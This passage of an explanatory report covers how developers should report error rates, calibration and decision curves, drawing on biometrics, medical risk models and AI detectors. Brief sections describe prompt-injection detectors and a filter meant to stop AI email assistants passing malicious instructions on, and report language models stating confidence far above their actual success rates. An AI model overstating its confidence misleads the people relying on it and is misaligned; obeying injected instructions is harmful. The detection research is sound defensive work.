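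| Option | FPR | TPR | Height for X (slope 9) | Height for Y (slope 0.45) | Height for Z (slope 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 1% | 60% | **0.51** | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| A, middle | 5% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.73 | −3.75 |
| A, loose | 20% | 85% | −0.95 | 0.76 | −17.15 |
| B, strict | 1% | 40% | 0.31 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| B, middle | 5% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.73 | −3.75 |
| B, loose | 20% | 95% | −0.85 | **0.86** | −17.05 |
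| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | −8.00 | 0.55 | −89.00 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.00** |

The best options are the same as before. Z's line is so steep that it first touches both curves at the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing.

The slope between two neighbouring points shows whether a looser threshold is worthwhile. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face searches, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the true positive rate by 1.6 percentage points and the false positive rate by 2.5 points, a slope of 0.64. If half of all searches are for people who are in the database, this step is worthwhile only if the force considers a miss more than 1.6 times as bad as a false match. If only one search in ten is for someone in the database, a miss has to be more than 14 times as bad. The next step, from 0.80 to 0.75, has a slope of 0.05.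 Even if half of the searches are for people in the database, a miss would have to be about 21 times as bad as a false match to justify that step.

Many deployers instead demand a minimum true positive rate, such as finding at least 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues object that such a minimum can imply very different risk thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the false positive rate. For example, a deployer who insists on finding 75% of positive cases has to move System A from its strict setting to its middle one. This adds 2.4 false alarms for each extra case found if 10% of cases are positive, and 26 if 1% are. A deployer who would accept the first trade might well refuse the second, so a minimum rate cannot replace a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra case found.

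### How NIST reports fingerprint and face recognition

NIST has a well-developed way of reporting error rates at many thresholds. NIST's *MINEX III Report Card* (2026) for a fingerprint matcher made by the company Neurotechnology is a good example. It covers about 1.06 million comparisons of two prints from the same finger and 2.13 million comparisons of prints from different people. In biometrics, the false positive rate is known as the false match rate, and the share of genuine matches that a system misses is the false non-match rate. The report card includes the formulas for both rates, DET plots, a plot of each rate against the score threshold, and tables from which these figures come:

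| False match rate | Score threshold | Genuine matches missed (with 90% confidence bounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.22 | 0.188% ± 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 15.66 | 0.331% ± 0.009 |
| 0.01% | 28.32 | 0.55% ± 0.01 |

Moving from the first row to the last cuts false matches to a hundredth of the first row's rate and raises misses from about 2 to about 6 in 1,000. The last row also gives the threshold a buyer would set to get those error rates.

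These figures combine results for 49 programs that convert fingerprint images into the compact templates that the matcher compares. NIST also reports results for each program separately. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the matcher misses 0.27% of genuine matches with Neurotechnology's own templates and 2.1% with the worst of the others. A buyer that already has a database of another company's templates can look up the row for those templates.

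Buyers also use such results to set minimum standards. Under the US government's specification for federal identity cards, a matcher that compares two fingers must miss no more than 1% of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1%, whichever approved program made the templates. To meet the higher of the specification's two levels, it must also miss no more than 2% with a single finger at a false match rate of 0.01%, using templates from its own company. In effect, the government sets the false match rate it will tolerate and then compares products by how many genuine matches they miss.

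For face recognition, NIST's default false match rate is much stricter, at one in a million. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that more than 350 algorithms have entered the test that checks whether two photographs show the same person. In one category, a new algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of genuine matches at that false match rate and placed 112th.

According to Grother, a system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at about one in a million. At the opposite extreme, police investigators may have the software return the eight most similar faces, whatever their scores. If the person is not in the database, every such search produces false candidates, which a human reviewer must reject. Grother also describes a two-step approach that he attributes to the face-search company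 Clearview AI. If a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, the investigator may try again at 42 and get two leads to check. All these users can work from the same table of error rates, even though they want very different settings.

A single table for everyone can still hide large differences between groups. Grother reports results for an algorithm set to a threshold that should give about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam. A deployer whose users resemble the second group would get about 15 times as many false matches as one whose users resemble the first. Developers should therefore publish separate tables for groups whose error rates differ this much.

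### AI detectors at low false positive rates

Companies increasingly use language models to detect unsafe requests to chatbots, or answers with made-up facts. Most requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate means many wrongly blocked users. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) examines whether such detectors work better if they reason in writing before giving a verdict.

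Chegini and colleagues tested each model with reasoning switched on and off. The models included general-purpose ones such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and versions fine-tuned (trained further) for detection. The test cases came from well-known datasets of unsafe prompts and responses, and of answers that a source text did or did not support. Each case's score was the probability the model gave the word for a positive verdict, such as "Unsafe", at the point where it had to answer. Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. They also raised the threshold until the false positive rate was at most 1%, then measured how many positive cases the detector still found.

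Reasoning generally improved average accuracy, by up to 11.1% for the fine-tuned models, but it usually made the detectors worse at the strict setting. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to detect unsafe text found 40.0% of unsafe cases at a false positive rate of 1% without reasoning, and only 13.8% with it. At the default threshold, the reasoning version found 76.9% but also flagged 15.3% of safe cases. Suppose these rates held for a service that receives a million prompts, 10,000 of them unsafe. At the default threshold, the reasoning version would wrongly flag about 151,000 prompts. At the strict setting, either version would wrongly flag at most 9,900, but the version without reasoning would find 4,000 unsafe prompts and the reasoning version would find 1,380.

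This happens because reasoning pushes scores to the extremes. With reasoning, most scores in the safety test were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. In one example, a model initially gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, and 99% by the end of its reasoning. If more than 1% of safe cases get scores this high, the threshold has to be even higher to keep the false positive rate at 1%, and most unsafe cases then fall below it. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes had less extreme scores, so a high threshold could separate more of them from the correct detections.

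The effect was extreme on some datasets. On HarmBench, the fine-tuned safety model with reasoning found 89.0% of unsafe responses at the default threshold, but it also flagged 44.1% of the safe ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found no unsafe responses. Reasoning helped on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B found 70.6% of unsupported answers at the strict setting with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it flagged few supported answers at the default threshold, so the threshold did not have to rise much.

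A developer who looked only at accuracy would also have misjudged the effect of fine-tuning. With reasoning, fine-tuning Llama 3 on safety data raised accuracy by 2.9 points but lowered the share of unsafe cases found at a 1% false positive rate by 15.7 points. Without reasoning, it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points but raised that share by 8.2 points.

For detecting unsupported answers, averaging the scores with and without reasoning generally matched or beat the better of the two, and raised the result on CovidQA to 79.2%. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped. On one dataset, this raised the share that QwQ-32B found with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but switching reasoning off still gave better results overall. Chegini and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Developers can easily check this by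 publishing the full table for both modes. Deployers that tolerate many false alarms could then choose reasoning, and those that tolerate few could switch it off.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that detectors which ranked prompts well did not always perform well at low false positive rates. The paper tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. It compared methods ranging from word counts to fine-tuned neural networks, but did not study reasoning. No method was best on every test set. The neural networks did best overall, but a simple word-count method stayed competitive on a test set whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

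### How published error rates can mislead

A developer can choose which point on the curve to publish. The developer of system A could advertise that it finds 60% of positive cases with a false positive rate of only 1%, and the developer of system B could advertise that it finds 95%. Both claims would be true, but a buyer could not use them to compare the two systems. Even a small change in the reported false positive rate can greatly change the detection rate. Chegini and colleagues tested a fine-tuned detector of unsupported answers on CovidQA. With reasoning, it found 57.4% of the unsupported answers at a false positive rate of 1%, and 93.6% at 3%. A developer who chose between these settings after seeing the results could make the detector look mediocre or excellent. It is better to choose several false positive rates before the test and report the results at all of them, along with the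 full table.

Some systems also give too few distinct scores to reach low false positive rates. Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which they used as the score. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model found no unsafe cases on five of nine datasets without reasoning, and on four with it. The stated numbers ranked cases in much the same order as the model's internal probabilities, but many cases shared the same number. If 3% of safe cases have a stated confidence of 100, the strictest threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of 3%. A deployer could reach 1% only by acting on a random third of the cases with the top score, even though a line drawn on the ROC plot from the 3% point to the bottom left corner would suggest that 1% is possible.

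In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) found a similar problem in DonkeyRail, a public program meant to stop AI email assistants from passing on malicious instructions. It flags replies that closely resemble earlier emails. At the default threshold, it caught 11 of 19 replies that spread an instruction to further assistants, and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate ones. Xiao then used a separate set of 192 legitimate replies to choose a higher threshold, just above the fourth-highest score, to allow at most three false alarms in that set. There were none, so the four highest scores must have been equal. At this threshold, the program caught only one of the 19 harmful replies.

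NIST guards against coarse scores in two ways. A fingerprint matcher must produce at least 512 distinct scores when it compares prints from different people. For each target false match rate, NIST also reports the lowest miss rate among the thresholds that meet the target. If a matcher's false match rate jumps from 0% to 3% between one threshold and the next, its result for a 1% target is its miss rate at 0%, which is higher than its miss rate at 3%.

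Xiao also found that DonkeyRail's published error rates were wrong. When no test case scored exactly 0.5, the chosen threshold, DonkeyRail's code estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between the rates at the nearest scores on either side, instead of counting the flagged cases. In the ten-case example above, this method would give a false positive rate of 25% at a threshold of 0.65, when the true rate is 17%.

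The error from linear interpolation is largest when a system has few distinct scores. One version of DonkeyRail asked a single yes-or-no question about how similar two texts were, so it could give only two scores. Its false positive rate was 1.5% at the higher score and 100% at the lower one, where it flagged everything. Any threshold between the two gives 1.5%, but interpolation gives about 50% halfway. The published rate was 0.500036, while a direct count gave 23 false positives among 1,500 negative cases. A deployer with 1,000 legitimate replies a day would expect about 500 false alarms from the published rate but would get about 15.

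All 21 published versions had a wrong true or false positive rate, though some errors were smaller. The version that combined three measures of similarity had a published false positive rate of 2.2%, but the correct rate was 1.9%. Checking the number of false positives would have revealed the mistake, but checking the AUROC would not, because it was correct. A false positive rate of 0.500036 among 1,500 cases, for example, means 750.05 false positives, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number.

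## Reporting whether scores can be read as probabilities

To use a table of error rates, a deployer has to know its own prevalence and calculate which score threshold minimizes its expected loss. If the scores are calibrated, the deployer can skip this step and use its risk threshold as the score threshold. Developers therefore need to show whether their scores are calibrated and, if not, where they are too high or too low.

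### Why calibrated scores work for any costs

The proof starts with all the cases that have the same score v. If the scores are calibrated, a share v of these cases are positive, so flagging them leads to a lower loss when v is greater than t. A deployer who knows only the scores cannot tell these cases apart, so no other rule does better on them. This holds at every score, so no other rule does better overall.

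*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. This person should take the umbrella whenever a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain, even if a better forecaster could have said exactly which days would be wet. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that scores must be calibrated if people can safely trust them for every possible decision.

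Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call this guarantee "no regrets" and add a second, "no surprises", which means that a deployer can work out its expected losses from the scores before it knows any outcomes. If it flags 100 cases with an average score of 30%, it can expect about 70 false alarms.

Neither guarantee means the system is useful. A system that gives every case the prevalence as its score is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. Calibration results should therefore accompany the AUROC or the table of error rates, not replace them.

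### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. Their test of ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model, on 894 women shows what a developer can publish at each level.

| Level | What has to be true | What to publish | Result for ADNEX (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the prevalence | Ratio of observed to expected positive cases | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29) |
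| Weak | The scores are also neither too extreme nor too moderate on average | Calibration intercept and slope | Intercept 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01), slope 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) |
| Moderate | At every score, the share of positive cases equals the score | Smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals | Scores too low across almost the whole range |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of the system's inputs | Calibration plots by subgroup | Separate plots by menopausal status |

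The expected number of positive cases is the sum of all the scores. For ADNEX it was about 353, but 434 women had malignant tumours, which gives the ratio of 1.23. The model's average probability was about 40%, while the true share was 49%.

The intercept and slope describe the error on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The intercept is the constant added to every log-odds to make the average predicted risk correct. Adding 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.25. An ADNEX score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which the correction raises to 2.25 to 9, or a probability of 20%. A surgeon who operates at a score of 10% is therefore using a risk threshold of about 20%, which means accepting up to four unneeded advanced operations for each needed one, instead of nine. To operate at a true risk of 10%, the surgeon would need a score threshold of about 5%.

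The slope shows whether the scores are too spread out. It is the multiplier for the scores' log-odds that best fits the outcomes. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, the outcome would occur in 75% of cases scored at 90%, and in 25% of cases scored at 10%. ADNEX's slope is close to 1, so its main problem is that its scores are too low overall.

This matters less to the surgeon than one might expect from the doubling of the risk. At a score threshold of 10%, ADNEX missed 20 malignant tumours and flagged 164 benign ones. If each miss counts as nine unneeded operations, the total harm equals 344 unneeded operations. Van Calster and colleagues found that the best score threshold under this weighting was 6%, where the harm equals about 317. Trusting the scores therefore added harm equal to about 27 unneeded operations among 894 women. The added harm is small because the women whose treatment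 would change have true risks not far above 10%, where operating is only slightly better than not operating.

The proof above requires moderate calibration. To check it, the developer plots the share of positive cases against the score. A calibrated system's curve follows the diagonal, and a curve above the diagonal means the scores are too low. The simplest plot sorts the cases into five or ten groups by score, but its appearance depends on where the developer divides the groups. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve with confidence intervals. They advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a common significance test of calibration, because it can miss a serious error in a small study and detect a trivial one in a very large study.

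The plot also shows which deployers an error affects. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model for patients with iron deficiency anaemia. Its scores were accurate up to about 17%, but patients with a score of 30% had a true risk of about 20%. A clinic that investigates patients who score above 5% can trust the scores. A clinic with a threshold of 25% would investigate patients whose true risk is below that threshold. Few patients are affected, because 92% scored below 17.5%.

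A deployer with a single threshold t can accept a weaker property than moderate calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a model as calibrated at a risk value r if a share r of the cases that score r are positive. If the scores are calibrated at t, and true risk always rises with the score, every case that scores above t has a true risk above t. Scores other than t can then misstate the risk without changing any of that deployer's decisions.

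Strong calibration is practically unachievable, according to Van Calster and colleagues, but subgroup plots can reveal the worst failures. Suppose 1,000 people score 20%, but half belong to a group with a true risk of 10% and half to a group with a true risk of 30%. The overall plot would show perfect calibration at that score. But a deployer with a threshold of 15% would flag all 1,000 people when it should flag only the second group.

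### Expected calibration error and what it can hide

Many developers of machine learning systems summarize the calibration plot in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the cases into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the share of positive cases in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. ADNEX's ECE was 0.091, so its scores were off by about nine percentage points on average.

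The ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, half of the cases are negative and score 49%, and the other half are positive and score 51%. With ten bins of equal width, a boundary at 50% separates the two halves, and the ECE is 0.49. With eleven, all the cases fall into the middle bin, where the average score and the share of positive cases are both 50%, so the ECE is 0.

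An average also hides where the errors are. In this hypothetical example, two systems give the same scores to 1,000 cases each:

| Number of cases | Score | Share positive, system C | Share positive, system D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 8% | **28%** | 8% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | **80%** |

Both systems have an ECE of 0.02, because each is wrong by 20 points for a tenth of its cases. A deployer with a risk threshold of 10% can safely trust D. If it used C, it would not flag the middle group and would miss 28 positive cases, which it considers as bad as 252 false alarms. Flagging the group would have caused only 72 false alarms. A deployer with a threshold of 70% can trust C but not D, because D scores 100 cases at 60% and the deployer would not flag them, even though 80 are positive.

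Gopalan and Hu show that if a deployer's best and worst outcomes differ by at most 1, a deployer that trusts the scores loses at most twice the ECE per case, compared with the best possible use of the same scores. This bound is of little use when positive cases are rare. If 1% of cases are positive and each miss is a loss of 1, flagging nothing loses only 0.01 per case, while an apparently excellent ECE of 0.01 still allows a loss of 0.02. The bound also applies to the exact ECE, calculated without bins, which Gopalan and colleagues say cannot be estimated in general from any finite number of cases. Deployers therefore need the plot even if developers report a binned ECE.

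### Calibration for a stated range of decisions

A developer can instead aim for scores that are reliable for particular decisions, which *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) calls decision calibration. The developer chooses and publishes a set of loss functions, which specify how bad each kind of error is. Each deployer then checks whether its own loss function is in the set.

For yes-or-no decisions, the set can be a range of risk thresholds, such as 5% to 40%. The scores are decision calibrated for this range if, at every threshold in it, the average score of the flagged cases equals the share of them that are positive, and the same is true of the unflagged cases. This is easier to achieve than moderate calibration. For example, cases that score 60% could be positive 70% of the time if opposite errors at higher scores offset this one.

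A deployer whose costs are in the set gets limited versions of the two guarantees above. It can calculate its expected loss in advance, and it cannot do better by using a threshold meant for another deployer in the set. The second guarantee does not cover rules outside the set, such as a threshold of 50% in this example.

Omniprediction goes further by using a single system to serve a large family of loss functions. For each loss function, an omnipredictor does about as well as the best rule in a fixed benchmark collection, even if the deployer could choose that rule using its own loss function. Gopalan and Hu describe how researchers achieved this through multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping subgroups. But if every rule in the collection is poor, an omnipredictor can be poor too. The guarantee also applies only to cases from the same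 population as the data.

### What recalibration can repair

If the scores are not calibrated, a developer or deployer with labelled cases can correct them. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the score. Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX in a similar way:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

The correction cut the ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and brought the ratio of observed to expected cases to exactly 1. The ratio had to be 1 because the researchers fitted the correction to the same women they tested it on. A developer should test a correction on separate cases.

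Isotonic regression allows any correction that never decreases as the score rises. The usual algorithm starts with the share of positive cases at each score and merges neighbouring scores whenever the higher one has a lower share. In the earlier ten-case test, the case that scored 0.3 was positive and the one that scored 0.4 was negative, so the algorithm merges them. It keeps merging until the five cases from 0.3 to 0.7, two of them positive, all get 40%. The three cases below them get 0%, and the two above get 100%. Probabilities of 0% and 100% are not credible from so few cases, so isotonic regression needs far more than ten.

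Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, isotonic regression does about as well as the best non-decreasing correction for every proper scoring rule at once, so the developer does not need to know how deployers weigh different errors. Platt scaling has only two parameters, which makes it safer with few cases but less flexible. For example, it could not fully fix the gastrointestinal cancer model, because lowering the scores above 17% would also change the accurate scores below it.

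Neither method can fix a poor ranking. ADNEX's AUROC was still 0.911 after the correction. Correcting the scores would not help in the subgroup example above either, because both groups have the same score and would get the same new one. A correction can also stop working when the population changes, for instance if positive cases become more common.

A developer can show which deployers would gain from recalibration by plotting two curves, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025). One curve shows each deployer's loss from errors when it uses its risk threshold as the score threshold. The other shows its loss at the best possible score threshold. The gap between the curves is the loss that recalibration could avoid for a deployer with that risk threshold, such as the 27 unneeded operations for a surgeon who uses ADNEX at 10%.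 This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the second curve uses thresholds picked with hindsight.

### When a deployer can do without calibration

A deployer does not need calibrated scores if it has the full table of error rates and knows its own prevalence and how much it loses from each type of error. A deployer with enough labelled cases of its own does not need the table either, because it can measure its losses at each score threshold. As Flores and colleagues point out, choosing the best threshold from data amounts to recalibrating the scores.

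This works best when the deployer uses one threshold for everyone. The bank in Elkan's example needs a different risk threshold for each payment size, so it would have to find the matching score for each one, which is as much work as calibrating the whole range. Probabilities are also necessary when people will read the scores, for example when a patient is deciding whether a 15% chance of cancer justifies an operation.

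### How well calibrated language models are

For a language model, each case can be an answer, which is positive if it is correct, and the score is the model's confidence in that answer. If the confidence is calibrated, a deployer can decide which answers to use without checking, based on how bad a wrong answer would be for it.

Developers rarely publish the calibration results that deployers need to judge whether scores can be read as probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had.

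A developer also has to specify which kind of confidence it measured. It could be token probabilities, which the model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes, or stated confidence, which is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that one can be well calibrated while the other is not, and that users normally see only the text.

Token probabilities are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. That training tends to worsen their calibration. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which the confidence these trained models stated was more reliable than their token probabilities. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret for longer answers, because a model splits the probability among the many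 ways to phrase the same correct answer.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale regardless of how well they perform. The paper's method estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right, then adjusts that activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most deployers of commercial models lack.

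ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. Some questions were unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

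These results only partly measure calibration, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but its Brier score would have been 0.143, worse than its actual score. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues call it the best calibrated.

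Confidence can be much less reliable on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model's average stated probability for those 87 was 62%, but it solved nine (10%).

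| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513. Part of this error probably arose because the model chose problems that looked solvable to it, which would include many whose difficulty it underestimated. The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. Conversely, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

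A table like this one can make even badly calibrated confidence useful. Suppose a solution is worth five times the cost of an attempt. An attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. A mathematician who trusted the stated probabilities would have the model attempt all 87 problems, spending 87 units to gain 45. A mathematician who had seen the table could have it attempt only the nine problems rated 80% or higher, spending 9 units to gain 15. The gain of 15 is optimistic, because the cut-off was chosen using results on the same problems.

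## Decision curves: reporting the net benefit of using a system

A deployer with a table of error rates still has to work out whether using the system is better than acting on every case or on none. The developer can do this in advance for a range of risk thresholds and plot the results. This is called decision curve analysis. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed the method because accuracy measures ignored the consequences of decisions, and full decision analyses often required extra data. The method needs only the test results and a range of thresholds. Close to 2,000 papers a year now mention it in their abstracts, nearly all of them medical.

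### Net benefit

Suppose that flagging a positive case instead of leaving it alone is worth C_FN, and flagging a negative case costs C_FP. If a system produces TP true positives and FP false positives in n cases, using it instead of doing nothing gains, per case,

C_FN × TP/n − C_FP × FP/n.

Dividing by C_FN expresses the gain in true positives, so nobody has to put a value on health or money. The only unknown left is the ratio C_FP/C_FN, and the risk threshold supplies it. Since t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) and 1 − t = C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), dividing the first by the second gives t/(1 − t) = C_FP/C_FN. The result, which Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, derive in much the same way, is the net benefit:

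NB = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. At 50%, the weight is 1, so a single false positive cancels out one true positive.

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours among 894 women at a threshold of 10%. Its net benefit is 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.443. Advanced surgery for all the women would treat all 434 malignant tumours and 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of 434/894 − 460/894 × 1/9 = 0.428. Advanced surgery for none has a net benefit of 0. ADNEX is therefore the best of the three options for a surgeon with this threshold.

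The gain of 0.0144 over operating on everyone is easier to understand as a number of operations avoided, the format Vickers and colleagues recommend when acting on everyone is the usual practice. Compared with that policy, using ADNEX spares 296 women an unneeded advanced operation but misses 20 malignant tumours. If each missed tumour counts as nine unneeded operations, the 20 misses offset 180 of the operations avoided, leaving a net saving of 116, or about 13 per 100 women.

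Net benefit also equals the prevalence minus the loss from errors, measured in misses. At any one threshold, the system with the higher net benefit therefore has the lower expected loss. A perfect system would reach the maximum net benefit, which equals the prevalence. Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide net benefit by this maximum, which gives 91% for ADNEX and 88% for operating on everyone. The heights in the earlier table for systems A and B are the same quantity. Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists object to dividing by prevalence, because prevalence is part of what makes a system useful. Achieving 91% of the possible benefit matters much less if only one case in 10,000 is positive.

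### Drawing the curve

The procedure below adapts the steps in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016).

1. Define the decision: what a deployer will do with a flagged case, and what it would do without the system.
2. Agree on a range of plausible risk thresholds with people who know or bear the consequences.
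3. At each threshold t in the range, flag the cases that score t or higher, count the true and false positives, and calculate the net benefit.
4. Repeat this for any competing system, and for acting on every case and on none.
5. Plot all the results against t.

Acting on no cases always has a net benefit of 0. For acting on every case, it is

prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t),

which equals the prevalence at a threshold of 0 and falls to zero when t equals the prevalence. For the women in the ADNEX test, it falls from 0.458 at a threshold of 5% to 0.142 at 40%, and reaches zero at about 49%.

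The first step matters because a system can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Duarte and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether an elderly patient will die within six months. It beat both defaults at thresholds from 5% to 25%. They concluded that doctors could use it to choose patients for a conversation about future care, which makes sense even at a fairly low risk. They advised against using it for hospice referrals, which generally require a risk above 25%.

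### Choosing the plausible range

To choose the range, people only need to rule out unreasonable thresholds, not find the correct one. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist deciding when to biopsy men for high-grade prostate cancer. The urologist's own threshold is 10%, but some colleagues would act at 6% or 7%. The urologist reasons that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have the disease and the biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men. Some older patients might wait until their risk reaches 15%, but few would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%, so the range is 5% to 20%.

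Van Calster and colleagues interpret the clinicians' threshold range for ADNEX, 5% to 40%, as meaning that a risk below 5% is always too low for advanced surgery and a risk above 40% is always too high for conservative surgery. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both defaults throughout this range, so a surgeon can decide to use it without first choosing an exact threshold.

Sources disagree somewhat about whom to consult when choosing thresholds. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose them before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups. Vickers and colleagues think patients need not take part directly, because a doctor can set a range wide enough to cover their preferences. That seems reasonable for biopsies, which urologists often discuss with patients. It is less convincing for uses such as police face searches,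 where an officer may have little idea how bad a false match is for the person matched.

A decision curve is unnecessary if everyone already agrees on a threshold, because the net benefit at that threshold is enough. The system cannot guide the decision when nobody has any idea of a threshold, since nobody could say whether a risk of 40% is high or low.

### Systems that do worse than a simple default

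A decision curve can show that a seemingly good test would do harm. In a hypothetical example from Vickers and colleagues, 100 men have raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer, and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. Doctors currently biopsy all such men. A new marker is high in 72 of them, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer. The table gives the net benefit per 100 men.

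| Risk threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if the marker is high | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **21.1** | 19.4 | 0 |
| 10% | **16.7** | 16.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 6.3 | **9.5** | 0 |

The marker finds 88% of the cancers and avoids 25 unneeded biopsies, yet doctors with a threshold of 10% would do slightly better by biopsying every man. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains why. A system beats acting on nobody if the share of positive cases among those it flags is above the threshold t, and it beats acting on everybody if the share among those it does not flag is below t. Here, 3 of the 28 men with a low marker have cancer, or 10.7%, so a doctor with a threshold below that would want to biopsy them too. Among the men with a high marker, 31% have cancer, so using the marker is the best option for thresholds between about 11% and 31%.

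ADNEX passes both tests at 10%, since 72% of the flagged women and 6% of the others had malignant tumours.

Nam and colleagues compared two real models that estimate the risk of finding prostate cancer in men with raised PSA. One had an AUROC of 0.61. The other had an AUROC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear whether either was good enough to use. The decision curve showed that neither was, because neither had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy until the threshold exceeded about 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high before having one.

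*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is below that of the better default at any threshold. This definition is too strict if it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Deployers need to know whether the model is harmful at the thresholds they might plausibly use.

### When a small gain is worth the trouble

Decision curves leave out any extra test, licence or staff time a system may need, so a gain in net benefit may not be worth having in practice, although in theory any gain is. The test trade-off, which is the reciprocal of the gain in net benefit, is the number of cases a deployer would have to put through the system for each additional true positive.

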